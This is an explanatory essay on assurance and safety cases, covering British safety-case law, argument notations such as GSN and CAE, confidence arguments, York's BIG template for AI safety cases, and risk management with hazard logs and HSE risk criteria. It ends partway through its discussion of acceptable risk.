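# Assurance cases as arguments, as risk management and as part of a safety management system

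## What an assurance case is, and three things it can mean

An assurance case is the reasoning and evidence that an organisation offers to show that a system has a required property in a stated context. The property is most often safety, and the case is then usually called a safety case in law and industry, but it may also be security or reliability. British law has required safety cases from the operators of nuclear sites, large chemical works, offshore platforms and railways, and developers of self-driving vehicles and of the most capable AI models have begun to write them too. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) uses "system" broadly, for anything from a network of pipes to a set of operating procedures.

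People who write, read and regulate assurance cases use the term in three senses, and a case that is good in one sense can be poor in another. Some mean an argument about a system. Others mean the record of how an organisation found and reduced its risks, or a part of how the organisation manages safety from day to day.

### Why following the rules was not enough

The older way to regulate a dangerous activity is to tell operators what to build and do. If an inspector finds that they have followed the code, everyone treats the result as safe. According to a British advisory committee cited by Allison (1995), society first punished people after something had gone wrong, and later began to prescribe rules in advance.

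In *The future of goal-based assurance cases*, Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra accept that prescription suits stable fields, where long experience supports accepted practice, but say that fast-moving technology needs something more explicit. Kelly describes a prescriptive requirement as a third party's expression of a safety argument. For example, someone once reasoned that vessels built in a certain way do not burst, and the rule records the conclusion but not the reasoning. An operator with an unusual plant can therefore follow every rule and still not know whether the reasoning applies to that plant.

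Kelly traces the change in Britain to accidents such as the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster and the Clapham rail crash, both in 1988. In his account the people responsible were not ignorant of safety, and they did not lack standards. The designers and operators had failed to show that they had thought about safety systematically and thoroughly. The regimes that followed moved the burden onto them. An operator now had to explain why its own operation was safe enough, with compliance as one part of the explanation. ("Enough" matters, since nobody can achieve absolute safety.)

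### The vocabulary, at a swimming pool

A *hazard* is a condition that can lead to harm, such as deep water in a public swimming pool. *Risk* is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. At the pool, this means both the chance that a swimmer drowns and the fact that drowning kills. McFadden, writing about the nuclear industry, remarks that the two words have become almost interchangeable in ordinary English, and defines risk by probability alone. Severity belongs in the definition because a drowning deserves more attention than a stubbed toe, even if the two are equally likely.

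Lifeguards, depth markings and a roped-off shallow end all reduce the risk, and what remains is the *residual risk*, which is never zero while there is water in the pool. The *duty holder* is the organisation legally responsible for safety and for the case, which here is the council or company that runs the pool, not the lifeguard. The *operating context* is the set of conditions to which the case is limited, such as a public session with two lifeguards on duty and no more than eighty swimmers. The case would not cover a midnight party in the same pool. Kelly illustrates why context matters with a house-brick, since it is hard to argue that a brick is safe without saying what people will do with it.

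Finally, a *safety management system* (SMS) is the set of policies, responsibilities, procedures and checks an organisation uses to manage safety continuously. At the pool, it includes the lifeguards' rota and training, the water tests, the incident book, and a manager who reads the book and makes changes in response.

### Two definitions

Bishop and his colleagues at Adelard, a London firm that develops and assesses safety cases, define a safety case as documented evidence that supplies "a convincing and valid argument" that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular surroundings. In a definition Kelly quotes, the UK Ministry of Defence's ship safety handbook, JSP 430, instead describes a safety case as "a comprehensive and structured set of safety documentation" for demonstrating the safety of a particular vessel or piece of equipment. According to the handbook, the documents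 should refer to safety arrangements and organisation, safety analyses, compliance with standards and best practice, acceptance tests, audits, inspections, feedback, and provision for safe use and emergencies.

The two definitions lead to different assessments, although they are easy to confuse because both involve documents and showing that something is safe. Suppose an assessor has a complete file on a patrol boat, with every audit and test certificate in place. An assessor who works mainly from the JSP 430 list looks for gaps, finds none and is nearly finished. One who works from Adelard's wording has barely begun, because they must still decide whether the documents together give good reason to believe that the boat is safe for its intended job in its intended waters. A complete file can fail that test if, for example, the crew ran every trial in a flat calm and the boat is meant for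 rougher water.

Kelly, who had reviewed a number of safety cases, describes documents with hundreds of pages of fault trees (diagrams of how component failures combine to cause an accident) and little explanation of what the fault trees show. He concludes that an organisation can have a document called the Safety Case without having a safety case. Unlike Adelard's definition, JSP 430's list also includes entries, such as organisation and audits, that concern the people who run the ship more than the ship itself.

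### How British law adopted the case

The nuclear industry came first. A 1957 fire at Windscale, where Britain made plutonium, led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and a nuclear inspectorate (*UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, Nuclear Engineering International). *Exploring the Role and Content of the Safety Case* (Conlin, Brabazon and Lee, 2003) dates the nuclear regime to 1971, citing that year's site-licensing regulations. Each site's licence conditions require the operator to produce safety cases and review them periodically.

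Accidents also led to the chemical rules. An explosion at Flixborough in 1974 destroyed a plant and killed 28 workers. The most significant of several other European accidents was a release of dioxin at Seveso, Italy, in 1976. Barrell (1992) describes how these events led to a European directive on major industrial hazards, which Britain implemented onshore through the Control of Industrial Major Accident Hazards Regulations of 1984 (CIMAH). Regulations for offshore installations followed in 1992. They shared some of CIMAH's principles and, in Barrell's judgement, went considerably beyond them. Britain introduced safety case regulations for the railways in 1994. In 1999 the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations (COMAH) replaced CIMAH and implemented a revised European directive.

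The current version is *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (2015). The operator of a new site in the upper hazard tier may not start construction, or later start operation, until it has received the authorities' conclusions on its safety report. It must also review the report at least every five years, and sooner if there is a major accident, relevant new knowledge, or a change to its safety management system that could have significant consequences for major accidents.

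### The trouble with "demonstration"

Under COMAH the operator writes a "safety report" to demonstrate certain things. People argued for years about what "demonstrate" meant. Guidance from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, defined it as "to show, justify or make the case/argument through the information given". Conlin and colleagues thought the difficulty arose partly because the dictionary sense of "demonstration" is scientific proof, and safety science cannot prove that a chemical plant will not explode. They read the regulations as implying a reasoned explanation, and proposed saying "argument" instead. They pointed out that nuclear licence conditions had avoided the problem by requiring documents that "justify" safety.

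In day-to-day dealings, the quarrel was more about how much evidence was enough. Patterson and Berentzen (2001) give the industry's side in *"Demonstration" Under COMAH*. Patterson managed process safety at the chemical company Hickson & Welch, and Berentzen worked for the Chemical Industries Association. Inspectors told operators that they wanted "demonstration not assertion", but then found it hard to explain the phrase in detail. Patterson and Berentzen imagine a plant that makes phosgene, a poisonous gas, in a pressure vessel. The vessel falls under pressure-system regulations, outside specialists inspect it, and their satisfactory reports are on file. Most operators would think that sufficient. An assessor may still ask which design standard the maker used, how that standard compares with the latest British one, who reassessed the vessel after the standard changed, how the operator knew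 that this person was competent, and how hot the vessel would get if its temperature control failed. Each question is reasonable, but each answer can lead to another. According to Patterson and Berentzen, the authorities had put questions very like these in writing before they would accept reports. At Hickson & Welch, the COMAH report took up about half of the safety, health and environment department's effort in 2000.

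In March 2001 the industry association and the regulators held a two-day workshop to settle the matter by writing examples. About a dozen people from each side split into four groups to write one model demonstration each, for a batch reactor, a warehouse, bulk liquid storage and pressurised equipment. None of the groups finished. Operators and regulators agreed on a good deal, but not on how much detail a report should contain, and the differences were especially large in the batch reactor group.

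Patterson and Berentzen call this a problem of description, not of safety. They observe that when the authorities served formal notices over inadequate reports, the notices generally required changes to the report and not to the plant. But inspectors may have asked only for better reports because they couldn't tell from the existing ones whether the plants were safe, and so didn't yet have grounds to demand changes to the plants.

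In later guidance, the European Commission (2005) interpreted "demonstrate" to mean "justify" or "argue the case", not "provide an absolute proof", because finding hazards and analysing risks always involve some uncertainty. Under the guidance, a demonstration should be convincing, systematic and proportionate in extent to the risk. Assessors should usually take the information largely as presented and judge whether the conclusions are credible and logical, without exhaustive examination. The guidance is not binding, and deciding how many questions about the pressure vessel are proportionate is still a matter of professional judgement.

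### Three questions

The 1999 regulations have a schedule, *Purpose and Contents of Safety Reports*, that lists what the operator had to demonstrate. Three of the items are that the operator has put a major accident prevention policy and an SMS into effect, that it has identified the major hazards and taken the necessary measures against them, and that the design, construction, operation and maintenance of the installation incorporate adequate safety and reliability. (The others concern emergency plans and decisions about what others may build nearby.) These three are claims about an organisation, a process of dealing with risk and a physical installation, and a case can centre on any of them.

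In the argument form, the case is an argument from evidence to the claim that a system is safe in a particular setting. For the swimming pool, the writer would have to give good reasons to believe that this pool is safe for a public session under the stated conditions.

In the risk-management form, the case is the record and result of finding, judging and reducing risks. The pool's operator would list what could hurt people, say what it did about each hazard, and show that the remaining risk meets some standard, such as the British test of "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

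In the management-system form, the assurance case is part of the organisation's safety management system (SMS), or a demonstration that the SMS works. The main question is whether the organisation can maintain safety, for example whether it will still be training lifeguards and acting on the incident book next winter.

The answers can differ. For example, a well-run leisure company may open a new pool with a dangerous drain, or a safe pool may pass to an owner who stops training the staff. The table lists the typical differences. The "top claim" is the statement the whole case must establish, and a "hazard log" is the running record of hazards and their assessed risk, controls and status.

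| Form | Top claim | Object judged | Typical evidence | Typical judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | This system is safe enough for this use in this operating context | The system | Tests, analyses and operating experience, with the reasoning that connects them to the claim | A technical assessor who probes the reasoning |
| Risk management | The duty holder has found the hazards and reduced the risks to an acceptable level | The hazards and their controls | Hazard log, risk assessments, reasons for adopting or rejecting further controls | Whoever has authority to accept the residual risk, such as a safety committee or regulator |
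| Management system | The organisation can keep its operations safe as conditions change | The organisation | Policies, assigned responsibilities, training records, audits, responses to incidents | Auditors and inspectors who check that people follow the system |

The division is for analysis, and few real cases fit a single row. The COMAH schedule covers all three. Conlin and colleagues found that a British safety case commonly described the plant and the SMS, and included a risk assessment to show that risk was as low as reasonably practicable. In the nuclear industry, the licence imposes continuing duties on an organisation, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gives its inspectors a guide to safety cases with an appendix on how to structure claims, arguments and evidence.

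HARMONICS, a European research project on software for nuclear plants, divided the subject differently, into three strategies for justifying safety. *Safety Justification Frameworks*, by Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, describes them. A rule-based justification offers evidence that the developers complied with accepted standards. A goal-based justification offers evidence that the system behaves as intended. A risk-informed justification offers evidence that unintended behaviour is unlikely and that the remaining risks are acceptable. The paper's example is a control system that must guarantee some condition C in a plant, such as a temperature staying below a limit. Goal-based evidence about the system's specification would bear directly on C, and could come from checking the specification against a model of the plant. Risk-informed evidence would show that a system built to the specification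 would not do something unsafe. Rule-based evidence would show that the engineers wrote the specification by a sound method, and would typically not mention C.

The project planned to combine them, with goal-based claims as the core. Compliance with standards would add confidence in the evidence, for example that engineers had run the tests properly and on the right subsystem. A search for hazards would challenge the main claim.

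All three HARMONICS strategies concern one technical system. HARMONICS has a separate heading for compliance with standards, whereas in the table above compliance is a kind of evidence that could appear in any row. It has no heading for the organisation that runs the plant, and evidence about how people work counts only for what it shows about the product. There is therefore no obvious place to ask whether the operator will still be maintaining the software competently in ten years.

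## The case as an argument about a system

Defenders of presenting assurance cases as arguments hold that the reasoning in a case needs as much scrutiny as the evidence. A test report records what happened under certain conditions. Someone has to judge that those conditions are a good guide to the conditions the system will meet in use, and if the engineer doesn't write that judgement down, nobody else can check it.

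Civil aviation appears to manage without an explicit argument for the safety of its software. Developers of airliner software follow guidelines called DO-178C, which set 71 objectives for the most critical software but do not explain why meeting them makes the software fit to fly. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) reports that investigators had traced no serious airplane incident to faulty software, though they had traced some to faulty requirements, which fall outside the guidelines. John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, accepts that the practices work but still wants the argument in writing, because he says nobody really knows why they work. This does little harm while new aircraft resemble old ones, but it matters when a developer wants to replace a manual review with an automated analysis, because nobody can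 say exactly what the review contributed or whether the analysis contributes the same. DO-178C allows alternative methods if the developer supplies a rationale, but it contains no rationale of its own to compare it with.

On this view there is always an argument, written or not. The committee behind DO-178C must have had reasons for its objectives, and an engineer who accepts a test must have reasons for thinking it relevant. Once these reasons are written down, someone who doesn't share them can look for any that are weak.

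### Toulmin's six elements

Many writers of assurance cases took their idea of an argument from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who developed his model in the 1950s. Conlin and colleagues use a later version with six elements. As an example, suppose the council that runs the swimming pool wants to show that the main drain will not trap a swimmer. The drain has two outlets connected to one pump, so if a swimmer covers one outlet, water can still flow through the other.

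The *claim*, which the council wants others to accept, is that the drain will not hold a swimmer under water. The *grounds* are the specific facts that support it. An engineer covered each outlet in turn with a plate, measured the force needed to pull the plate free, and found that it stayed below a published limit. The *warrant*, which connects these facts to the claim, is the principle that a swimmer can push away from an outlet whose pull is below the limit. *The Toulmin pattern*, a short guide from Britain's defence research laboratory, Dstl, describes warrants as "rules, principles, inference-licences, or what you will".

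*Backing* is the experience that makes the warrant trustworthy, such as the trials and accident records from which experts set the limit. The *qualifier* is a phrase such as "very probably" that shows how much to rely on the conclusion. The *rebuttal* consists of exceptional circumstances in which the claim could fail, such as a missing drain cover or a towel over the second outlet.

Toulmin and his co-authors say that a sound argument needs a claim, grounds, a warrant and backing, and that a strong one also needs a qualifier and rebuttals. The hundreds of pages of fault trees that Kelly complained about provide grounds but no warrant.

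Rushby thinks Toulmin's influence on the field was unfortunate. In ordinary logic, people can check reasoning without knowing the subject. Anyone who accepts that A implies B, and accepts A, must accept B, whatever the letters stand for. Toulmin was interested in disputed subjects such as ethics and aesthetics, where people may not agree on premises, and in Rushby's view he gave up this separation between reasoning and subject matter. In the pool example, whether the warrant holds depends on facts about swimmers and suction, which logic can't supply. But the council could add the warrant as a premise. The conclusion would then follow by ordinary logic, and any doubt about swimmers and suction would be about that premise, which an expert could examine.

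Researchers at the University of York first tried to build safety arguments from small Toulmin arguments. Conlin and colleagues report that the researchers found the model too restrictive for the arguments in real safety cases and switched to their own notation.

### The two common notations

The York notation, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), dates from the early 1990s. The main alternative is Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), from Adelard. Both show an argument as a diagram, with the overall claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. The table lists the elements of GSN from the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard Version 3* (2021) beside those in Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*.

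| Job in the argument | GSN | CAE | At the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| State something that is true or false | Goal (rectangle) | Claim | The drain will not trap a swimmer |
| Explain how lower statements support a higher one | Strategy (parallelogram) | Argument | Consider each outlet in turn |
| Point to evidence | Solution (circle) | Evidence | The engineer's test report |
| Fix the scope or the meaning of terms | Context | Text attached to the claim | Public sessions, current pump |
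| State something without supporting it | Assumption (oval marked A) | No separate element | Both covers are in place |
| Give the reason for a claim or strategy | Justification (oval marked J) | No separate element | The outlets are the only openings with suction |

In GSN, an arrow with a solid head means one element supports another, and an arrow with a hollow head attaches context, an assumption or a justification. A hollow diamond marks a branch the writer has not yet developed. GSN doesn't allow loops, so a goal can't support itself, even indirectly. An assumption applies to everything below the point where the writer attaches it, while a justification applies only to its own element.

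The standard's main example concerns an unnamed control system, and its top goal is that the system is acceptably safe to operate. One branch covers three hazards. Formal verification, a mathematical check of the design, supports the goal that the developers have eliminated the first hazard, and fault tree analysis supports limits on the probabilities of the other two, of one in a million and one in a thousand per year. Another branch, on software quality, relies on safety integrity levels (SILs), which are grades of rigour in development. It assigns level 4 to the primary protection system and level 2 to the secondary one. The Working Group points out that a reader of the diagram could reasonably ask whether anyone has shown that these levels suit the hazards, and might then ask the developers for a justification.

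The diagram also has less obvious gaps. One context element is labelled "Control System Definition", and Rushby reports that such an element could be a claim that the system in use matches its definition, extra information, or only an explanation of what "control system" means. A developer may intend only the explanation, while an assessor assumes that somebody has checked the real system against its definition.

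Both notations also let the writer leave out the reasoning step. In GSN, a goal may connect to its subgoals with no strategy between them. Adelard allows the same in CAE when the approach is simple or familiar to the audience, though it recommends including the step. Rushby objects that different readers will then supply different reasons without noticing. His objection seems right, since the reasoning step distinguishes an argument from a list of claims and documents.

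### Deductive and inductive steps

A step in an argument is deductive if the claim must be true whenever the statements below it are true. It is inductive if those statements make the claim likely without guaranteeing it.

As an example of a deductive step, suppose a system must respond within 10 milliseconds and has three parts that work one after another. The developers show that the parts take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds, or 9 in total. The claim follows only with the further premise that passing data between the parts adds no more than 1 millisecond. Safety often can't be shown part by part in this way. Rushby observes that nobody can show that an airplane is safe by showing that its wheels, rudder and wings are each safe, because an accident can arise from the way sound parts interact.

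Rushby proposes that every step from claims to a higher claim should be deductive. Only the lowest steps, from evidence to a claim, would stay inductive, because no finite set of tests can guarantee how a system will behave. At those steps, an assessor would weigh all the evidence and decide whether it is strong enough to treat the claim as settled. The threshold would be higher where the risk is greater.

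Developers often argue that a system is safe because they have dealt with every hazard on a list. To make this step deductive, they must add a claim that the list is complete and that they have also dealt with combinations of hazards. They can only have inductive evidence that the list is complete, such as the methods they used and the people they consulted. The doubt about unlisted hazards therefore remains, but it is now attached to one explicit claim instead of being spread through the case.

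Rushby proposes the rule to counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. There is no agreed test for a good inductive step between claims, so writers are tempted to add more supporting material, which makes the argument harder to review. He calls the proposal radical and leaves open whether it will work in practice. The thresholds would have to be high in a large case, because small doubts accumulate. If a conclusion needs fifty independent claims and each is 99 percent likely to be true, the chance that all fifty are true is about 60 percent.

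### Looking for defeaters

A *defeater* is a reason that, if true, would break a step of the argument or make its claim false. Toulmin's rebuttals are defeaters that the writer has already thought of. Rushby compares defeaters to hazards. Just as an engineer asks how a system could go wrong, a reviewer can propose a plausible defeater for each step of an argument and check whether the step still holds.

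GSN has had symbols for challenges to an argument since 2021. A dashed arrow shows that a claim or a piece of evidence challenges some part of the argument, and a cross marks any part that the challenge defeats. A challenge can also be challenged. The Working Group warns reviewers to challenge the right part, because someone may have misused good evidence. In the earlier example of a patrol boat tested only in calm water, the trial reports may be sound, and the fault is in the link from them to the claim that the boat is safe in rough water. A reviewer who challenges the reports will get proof that the crew ran the trials correctly, which leaves the faulty link in place.

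Some methods in logic combine conflicting opinions into an overall verdict. Rushby thinks these methods are useful when people must act quickly on whatever information they have, but he thinks the parties to an assurance case should find out who is right.

### Keeping confidence separate from safety

Some information makes a case more believable without being a reason why the system is safe. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, in *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (2011), give software testing as an example. Test results may support a safety claim, but the tests may have covered too little, the testers may have departed from the procedure or tested the wrong version, and the results may have been corrupted before analysis. If a writer addresses all these doubts in the main argument, pages about test plans and tools separate one hazard from the next. Hawkins and colleagues describe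 such arguments as large and rambling, with weak points and missing steps that are easy to overlook.

They propose two connected arguments. The *safety argument* may contain only claims about the system and how it controls its hazards. The *confidence argument* gives reasons to believe the safety argument. Each link in the safety diagram can carry a small black square, called an *assurance claim point*, which refers to the part of the confidence argument about that link. The link may be a step between claims, a use of evidence, or a reliance on context such as a hazard list. For each of these links, the writer has to give grounds for trusting it, identify the gaps in knowledge about it (*assurance deficits*), and explain why the remaining gaps are tolerable.

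Their example is an imaginary insulin pump. The safety argument covers five hazards: too much insulin, too little, electric shock, infection and allergic reaction. It relies on the pump's design documents, so the confidence argument must address whether those documents are accurate. One deficit is that a word processor might have corrupted them. Hawkins and colleagues reply that there are no reports of such faults in the program, and that tests of the finished pump would reveal a serious mismatch. Another deficit is that patients might alter their pumps. The replies are that nobody has reported this and that the pump's own checks would probably detect it. In both cases the second reply is stronger, because a lack of reports is weak evidence unless someone was looking for the problem.

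The safety argument in the example also depends on how "command" is defined. It treats infusions that the patient commands separately from those the patient doesn't command. Some pumps accept instructions over Bluetooth, and if the definition doesn't say whether an attacker's instruction counts as a command, the argument may not cover such attacks in either branch.

Hawkins and colleagues accept that a developer can't remove every deficit, and say that the effort spent on each should reflect the risk it carries. Writing a confidence argument for every link may be impractical in a large case, so they would start with the links that matter most for reducing risk. They report clearer arguments and a smaller core argument, but only from what they call preliminary experience. They also expected most steps in safety cases to be inductive, so they differ from Rushby about what a good step looks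 like. Both they and Rushby dislike material that writers include just in case. GSN adopted the assurance claim point in its 2021 version.

### Conlin, Brabazon and Lee on British safety cases

The notations grew out of work on technical systems. Conlin and colleagues applied the same standard to whole industrial operations, developing ideas from expert advice to the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash. They complained that the usual British case described the plant and the SMS and attached a risk assessment, but contained no argument that these arrangements together produced safe operation.

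They found that the link between the risk assessment and the controls was often weak. Reports described controls without showing that they were fit for purpose. The assessments also tended to start too late in the reasoning. An oil refinery might assess the risks of alkylation, a process that can use highly toxic hydrofluoric acid, without asking why it had chosen that process or what alternatives it had rejected. Reports justified the SMS even less thoroughly. Companies described a system adapted from an international standard or a respected organisation's template, and left the reader to infer from its origin that it was good.

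According to Conlin and colleagues, the regulations encouraged this because they generally required a demonstration only for the technical measures and accepted a description of the rest. Attempts to analyse an organisation as engineers usually analyse a machine, by dividing it into components and working out how their failures combine, had also not succeeded. Conlin and colleagues suggest comparing the organisation with best-practice models and using "leading indicators", which are meant to show how safe an organisation is before a catastrophe happens.

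Their alternative opens with the claim that the duty holder "configures and manages its operation" so that it is safe, judged by the ALARP test. Warrants, backing and rebuttals follow. The duty holder would have to explain why it chose this SMS over another, and answer the objection that a different model would suit it better. It would need to know that experts disagree about how organisations stay safe. Conlin and colleagues remark that a person could read many safety cases without learning of this disagreement. The duty holder would also say who developed the argument and over what period, and include a plan for strengthening it.

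Conlin and colleagues put the safety case above the SMS, which becomes part of what the case has to justify. Companies had commonly treated the case as one document within the SMS. The case now leaves out detailed procedures, and inspectors check them on site instead. The regulator has two separate tasks. Validation means judging whether the argument is complete and strong enough, and verification means checking that the facts are right and that people do what the duty holder says they do.

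Conlin and colleagues also ask whether regulations should state a standard of proof: beyond all possible doubt, beyond a reasonable doubt, or on the balance of probabilities. ALARP sets how far a duty holder must reduce risk, but not how sure the regulator must be that it has done so. With a stated standard, the operators who argued over "demonstration" under COMAH would at least have known how certain the assessor needed to be.

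They then consider objections, including that safety science may be too weak to support such arguments. They concede that engineers can forecast the failure of a steel structure much better than the performance of a team facing a complex problem, but they deny that the science is insufficient and expect that exposing the gaps would encourage research. Even if it does, a duty holder making an honest argument might for now have to attach a very weak qualifier to the part about its own organisation.

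Another objection is that the proposal serves consultants, and that a safety case does more good if the workforce helps to write it. Conlin and colleagues call this naive. They argue that a visitor to a plant in an earthquake zone would trust a seismologist over the staff on the stability of the ground, and that organisational design is also a matter for experts. They add that there are better ways to involve workers, and that companies will rarely repeat the effort of the first case. The seismologist example favours their argument because staff know little about geology, but they may know better than any expert how the plant runs in practice, including which alarm the night shift ignores.

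They also reject the case as a tool for managing safety day to day. A document written for a regulator can't change fast enough for that, and a company that makes its safety case a front-line part of its SMS may have misunderstood what an SMS is for.

Conlin and colleagues do not report a trial of a case written their way. The GSN examples they cite mostly concern technical controls, and they say it is unclear how well the notation would work for a case that also covers the organisation.

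### York's BIG argument for AI

The University of York group has since extended the approach to AI. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets out a GSN template that joins separate arguments about ethics, the system around the AI, and the AI model. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded.

The ethical argument is at the top of the case. Its central claim is that benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy are distributed fairly among everyone the system affects. One supporting claim is that no group bears risk without receiving any benefit. This goes further than most safety cases, which cover the size of a risk but may not cover who bears it.

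The system argument comes next. Its claim is that the AI system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life, both within its defined operating context and if it leaves that context. The requirements come from the hazards, as in the example of a satellite that uses a neural network to detect wildfires. If the network misses a fire, firefighters may arrive late, so the alert service must locate a fire to within 200 metres, report it within three hours of its start, and identify 95 percent of the active fires that the satellite's instrument captures in the area of interest. False alarms could send crews to the wrong place, so they must be no more frequent than under the existing service, which averages 52 a month.

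Below that is an argument that the model meets the safety requirements passed down to it. This argument covers the model's training data, training, testing and deployment. Habli and colleagues illustrate the connection with a model that recommends drug doses for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Sudden changes in the dose of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, can seriously harm a patient. In 2,160 recorded dosing decisions, clinicians had made a large change 3 percent of the time, while the model recommended one 35 percent of the time. The developers penalized large changes during training and gave the model information about the relative change in dose, and the model's rate fell to 8 percent.

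A reader can trace this from a danger at the bedside to a term in a training formula, and Habli and colleagues value this traceability because it helps to establish who is accountable for what. But 8 percent is still more than twice the clinicians' rate, so someone has to argue at the system level that it is low enough. The reason might be that a doctor reviews each recommendation, but that would require evidence that doctors catch the bad ones.

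The template has another module for general-purpose models, whose developers do not know every use in advance. Habli and colleagues say that research on such arguments is at an early stage and has not yet had independent scrutiny. They also say that practical methods for turning ethical principles into requirements are scarce and that case studies are urgently needed. Their examples come from different systems, including a drone and a robot that helps people dress, and none covers the whole template.

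### What a successful argument settles

If an argument withstands serious attempts to defeat it, its conclusion about one system in one operating context is justified. GSN only makes the argument clearer. The Working Group states that using it does not establish that an argument is true, and leaves readers to decide whether the support is adequate. Rushby is most concerned about how many capable readers a case will have. Many specialists examine a published guideline, but perhaps only the developer and a regulator will examine a case written for a single system. He therefore recommends that developers adapt templates that a wider community has already reviewed.

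The definition of "safe enough" usually comes from outside the argument. The definition of "adequately safe" in the insulin pump example is given as context, as are the tolerability targets for the control system. An assessor can ask whether these are appropriate, but someone must first decide how much risk patients or neighbours should bear, and on what basis.

The argument also depends on conditions that people have to maintain. The council's claim about its drain assumes that both covers are in place. Stating this assumption lets the pool's manager know what to check, but it does not give anyone the job of checking the covers each morning or the authority to close the pool when one is missing.

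## The case as the record of risk management

People who treat a safety case as a record of risk management would start with the missing drain cover. In their view nobody can prove that a pool is safe, because covers come loose, pumps wear out and swimmers do things no engineer foresaw. The council can show only that it looked for the ways people could come to harm, judged each one by a standard set in advance, reduced the risks that fell short, and is still watching. The case exists so that somebody with authority can decide whether to accept a risk, spend money on reducing it or close the pool.

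The English judge Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated the loss of a Royal Air Force aircraft, is the best-known defender of this view. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he told a conference of nuclear engineers that the argument in a case should be that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe". He credited the idea to John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York. Most systems enter service with known limitations, so an honest case has to include where more work is needed. Listing dangers also counters the confirmation bias that concerned Rushby, because the search may turn up unwelcome ones.

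### From hazard to residual risk

Risk assessments are similar across industries. Brookes-Mann (2017), in *UK Nuclear Safety Cases*, lists the common steps as identifying hazards, assessing the risks, developing controls and reviewing them periodically. Two international standards describe the process in more detail. ISO 31000 applies to any organisation and any kind of risk. It defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes the risk of losing a contract as well as the risk of a death. ISO 14971 applies to medical devices and deals only with harm. A hospital pump that delivers morphine into a vein will serve as an example for both.

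The organisation first sets the scope of the work and the criteria for an acceptable risk. The criteria come first because people who have already seen the results can choose criteria that the results meet.

Next the team looks for hazards, both in the intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse. Guidance from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority has appendices on several ways to do this. In a failure modes, effects and criticality analysis, engineers ask how each part could fail and how much that would matter. In a hazard and operability study, a team goes through the design with prompts such as "more", "less" and "reverse". An event tree starts from one mishap and branches according to whether each safeguard works. Another appendix covers GSN, which readers can use to build an argument from the results.

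ISO 14971 separates three things that people often run together. The morphine is the hazard. If a nurse types 50 instead of 5.0, the patient is exposed to ten times the intended dose, which is a *hazardous situation*. If the patient stops breathing, that is the *harm*. The probability of harm is therefore a product:

$P = P_1 \times P_2$

Here $P_1$ is the probability that the hazardous situation arises, and $P_2$ is the probability that it leads to harm. Suppose the typing error gets through once in 10,000 infusions, and 1 in 20 of the resulting overdoses stops the patient's breathing. The probability of harm is then 1 in 200,000 per infusion. The team records severity separately. Where it has no numbers it can trust, it uses grades such as "remote" and "critical" and reads the risk off a grid.

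The team then compares each risk with the criteria and decides which ones need controls. ISO 14971 ranks safer design first, for example a weaker morphine solution, so that a tenfold error would do less harm. Protective measures come next, such as software that refuses a rate above a set limit. Warnings and training come last, because they work only if somebody remembers them at the right moment. The Ministry of Defence's *System Safety Risk Management* (2019) gives similar advice for military equipment and suggests drawing a "bow tie" to see where control of a risk depends entirely on procedures or protective clothing. The diagram has the dangerous event in the middle, its causes on one side, its consequences on the other, and the safeguards on the lines between them.

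The manufacturer must check that each control is in place and works, and whether it has created a new danger. For example, a limit on the pump's rate could stop a doctor from giving a large enough dose to a patient in severe pain. The risk that remains with the controls in place is the residual risk. If it is still too high and no further control is practicable, the manufacturer may weigh it against the pump's medical benefit.

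ISO 14971 also requires the manufacturer to judge the *overall residual risk* before release. Forty small risks may each be acceptable but unacceptable together. The standard lets the manufacturer choose the method for this judgement, as it lets the manufacturer set the criteria.

After release, complaints and incidents can prompt a review of any of these decisions. The Ministry of Defence wants the people responsible to also question whether the original methods for finding hazards were valid. Otherwise, a yearly review may only confirm that the list of hazards has not changed.

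### One entry in a hazard log

The hazard log holds the results. According to the Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log*, the log should let a reader trace what people decided, when and why, and find the analysis behind each decision. A closed hazard stays in the log so that a later reader can see somebody considered it. An entry for the swimming pool's drain might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
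|---|---|
| Hazard | Suction at the main drain |
| Possible causes of harm | Missing cover; both outlets blocked at once |
| Harm | A swimmer is held under water and drowns |
| Risk before controls | Severity: catastrophic. Likelihood: occasional |
| Controls | Two outlets on one pump; fixed covers; check of both covers every morning; emergency stop for the pump |
| Evidence | Pull test on each outlet; log of morning checks |
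| Residual risk | Severity: catastrophic. Likelihood: improbable |
| Owner | Pool manager |
| Status | Open until staff have tested the emergency stop |

The entry gives the pool manager the job of checking the covers and shows that something remains to be done, which the argument about the drain could not do by itself. But it leaves out almost all of the reasoning. It lists the pull test without its warrant. It also lowers the likelihood from "occasional" to "improbable" without showing how much of the reduction comes from the second outlet, which is always there, and how much from the morning check, which somebody may skip.

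### How much risk is acceptable

Risk management needs an outside criterion for how much risk is acceptable. British practice takes its criterion for the risk to any one person from the HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). The HSE suggests that a worker's risk of death from an activity should not exceed 1 in 1,000 per year, and that the risk to a member of the public who has it imposed on them should not exceed 1 in 10,000. It regards a risk below about 1 in a million per year as broadly acceptable for either group. These figures are guidelines, not legal limits.

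A limit on each person's risk can miss a rare disaster that kills many people at once, so the HSE also suggests that an accident causing 50 or more deaths should have a frequency below 1 in 5,000 per year.

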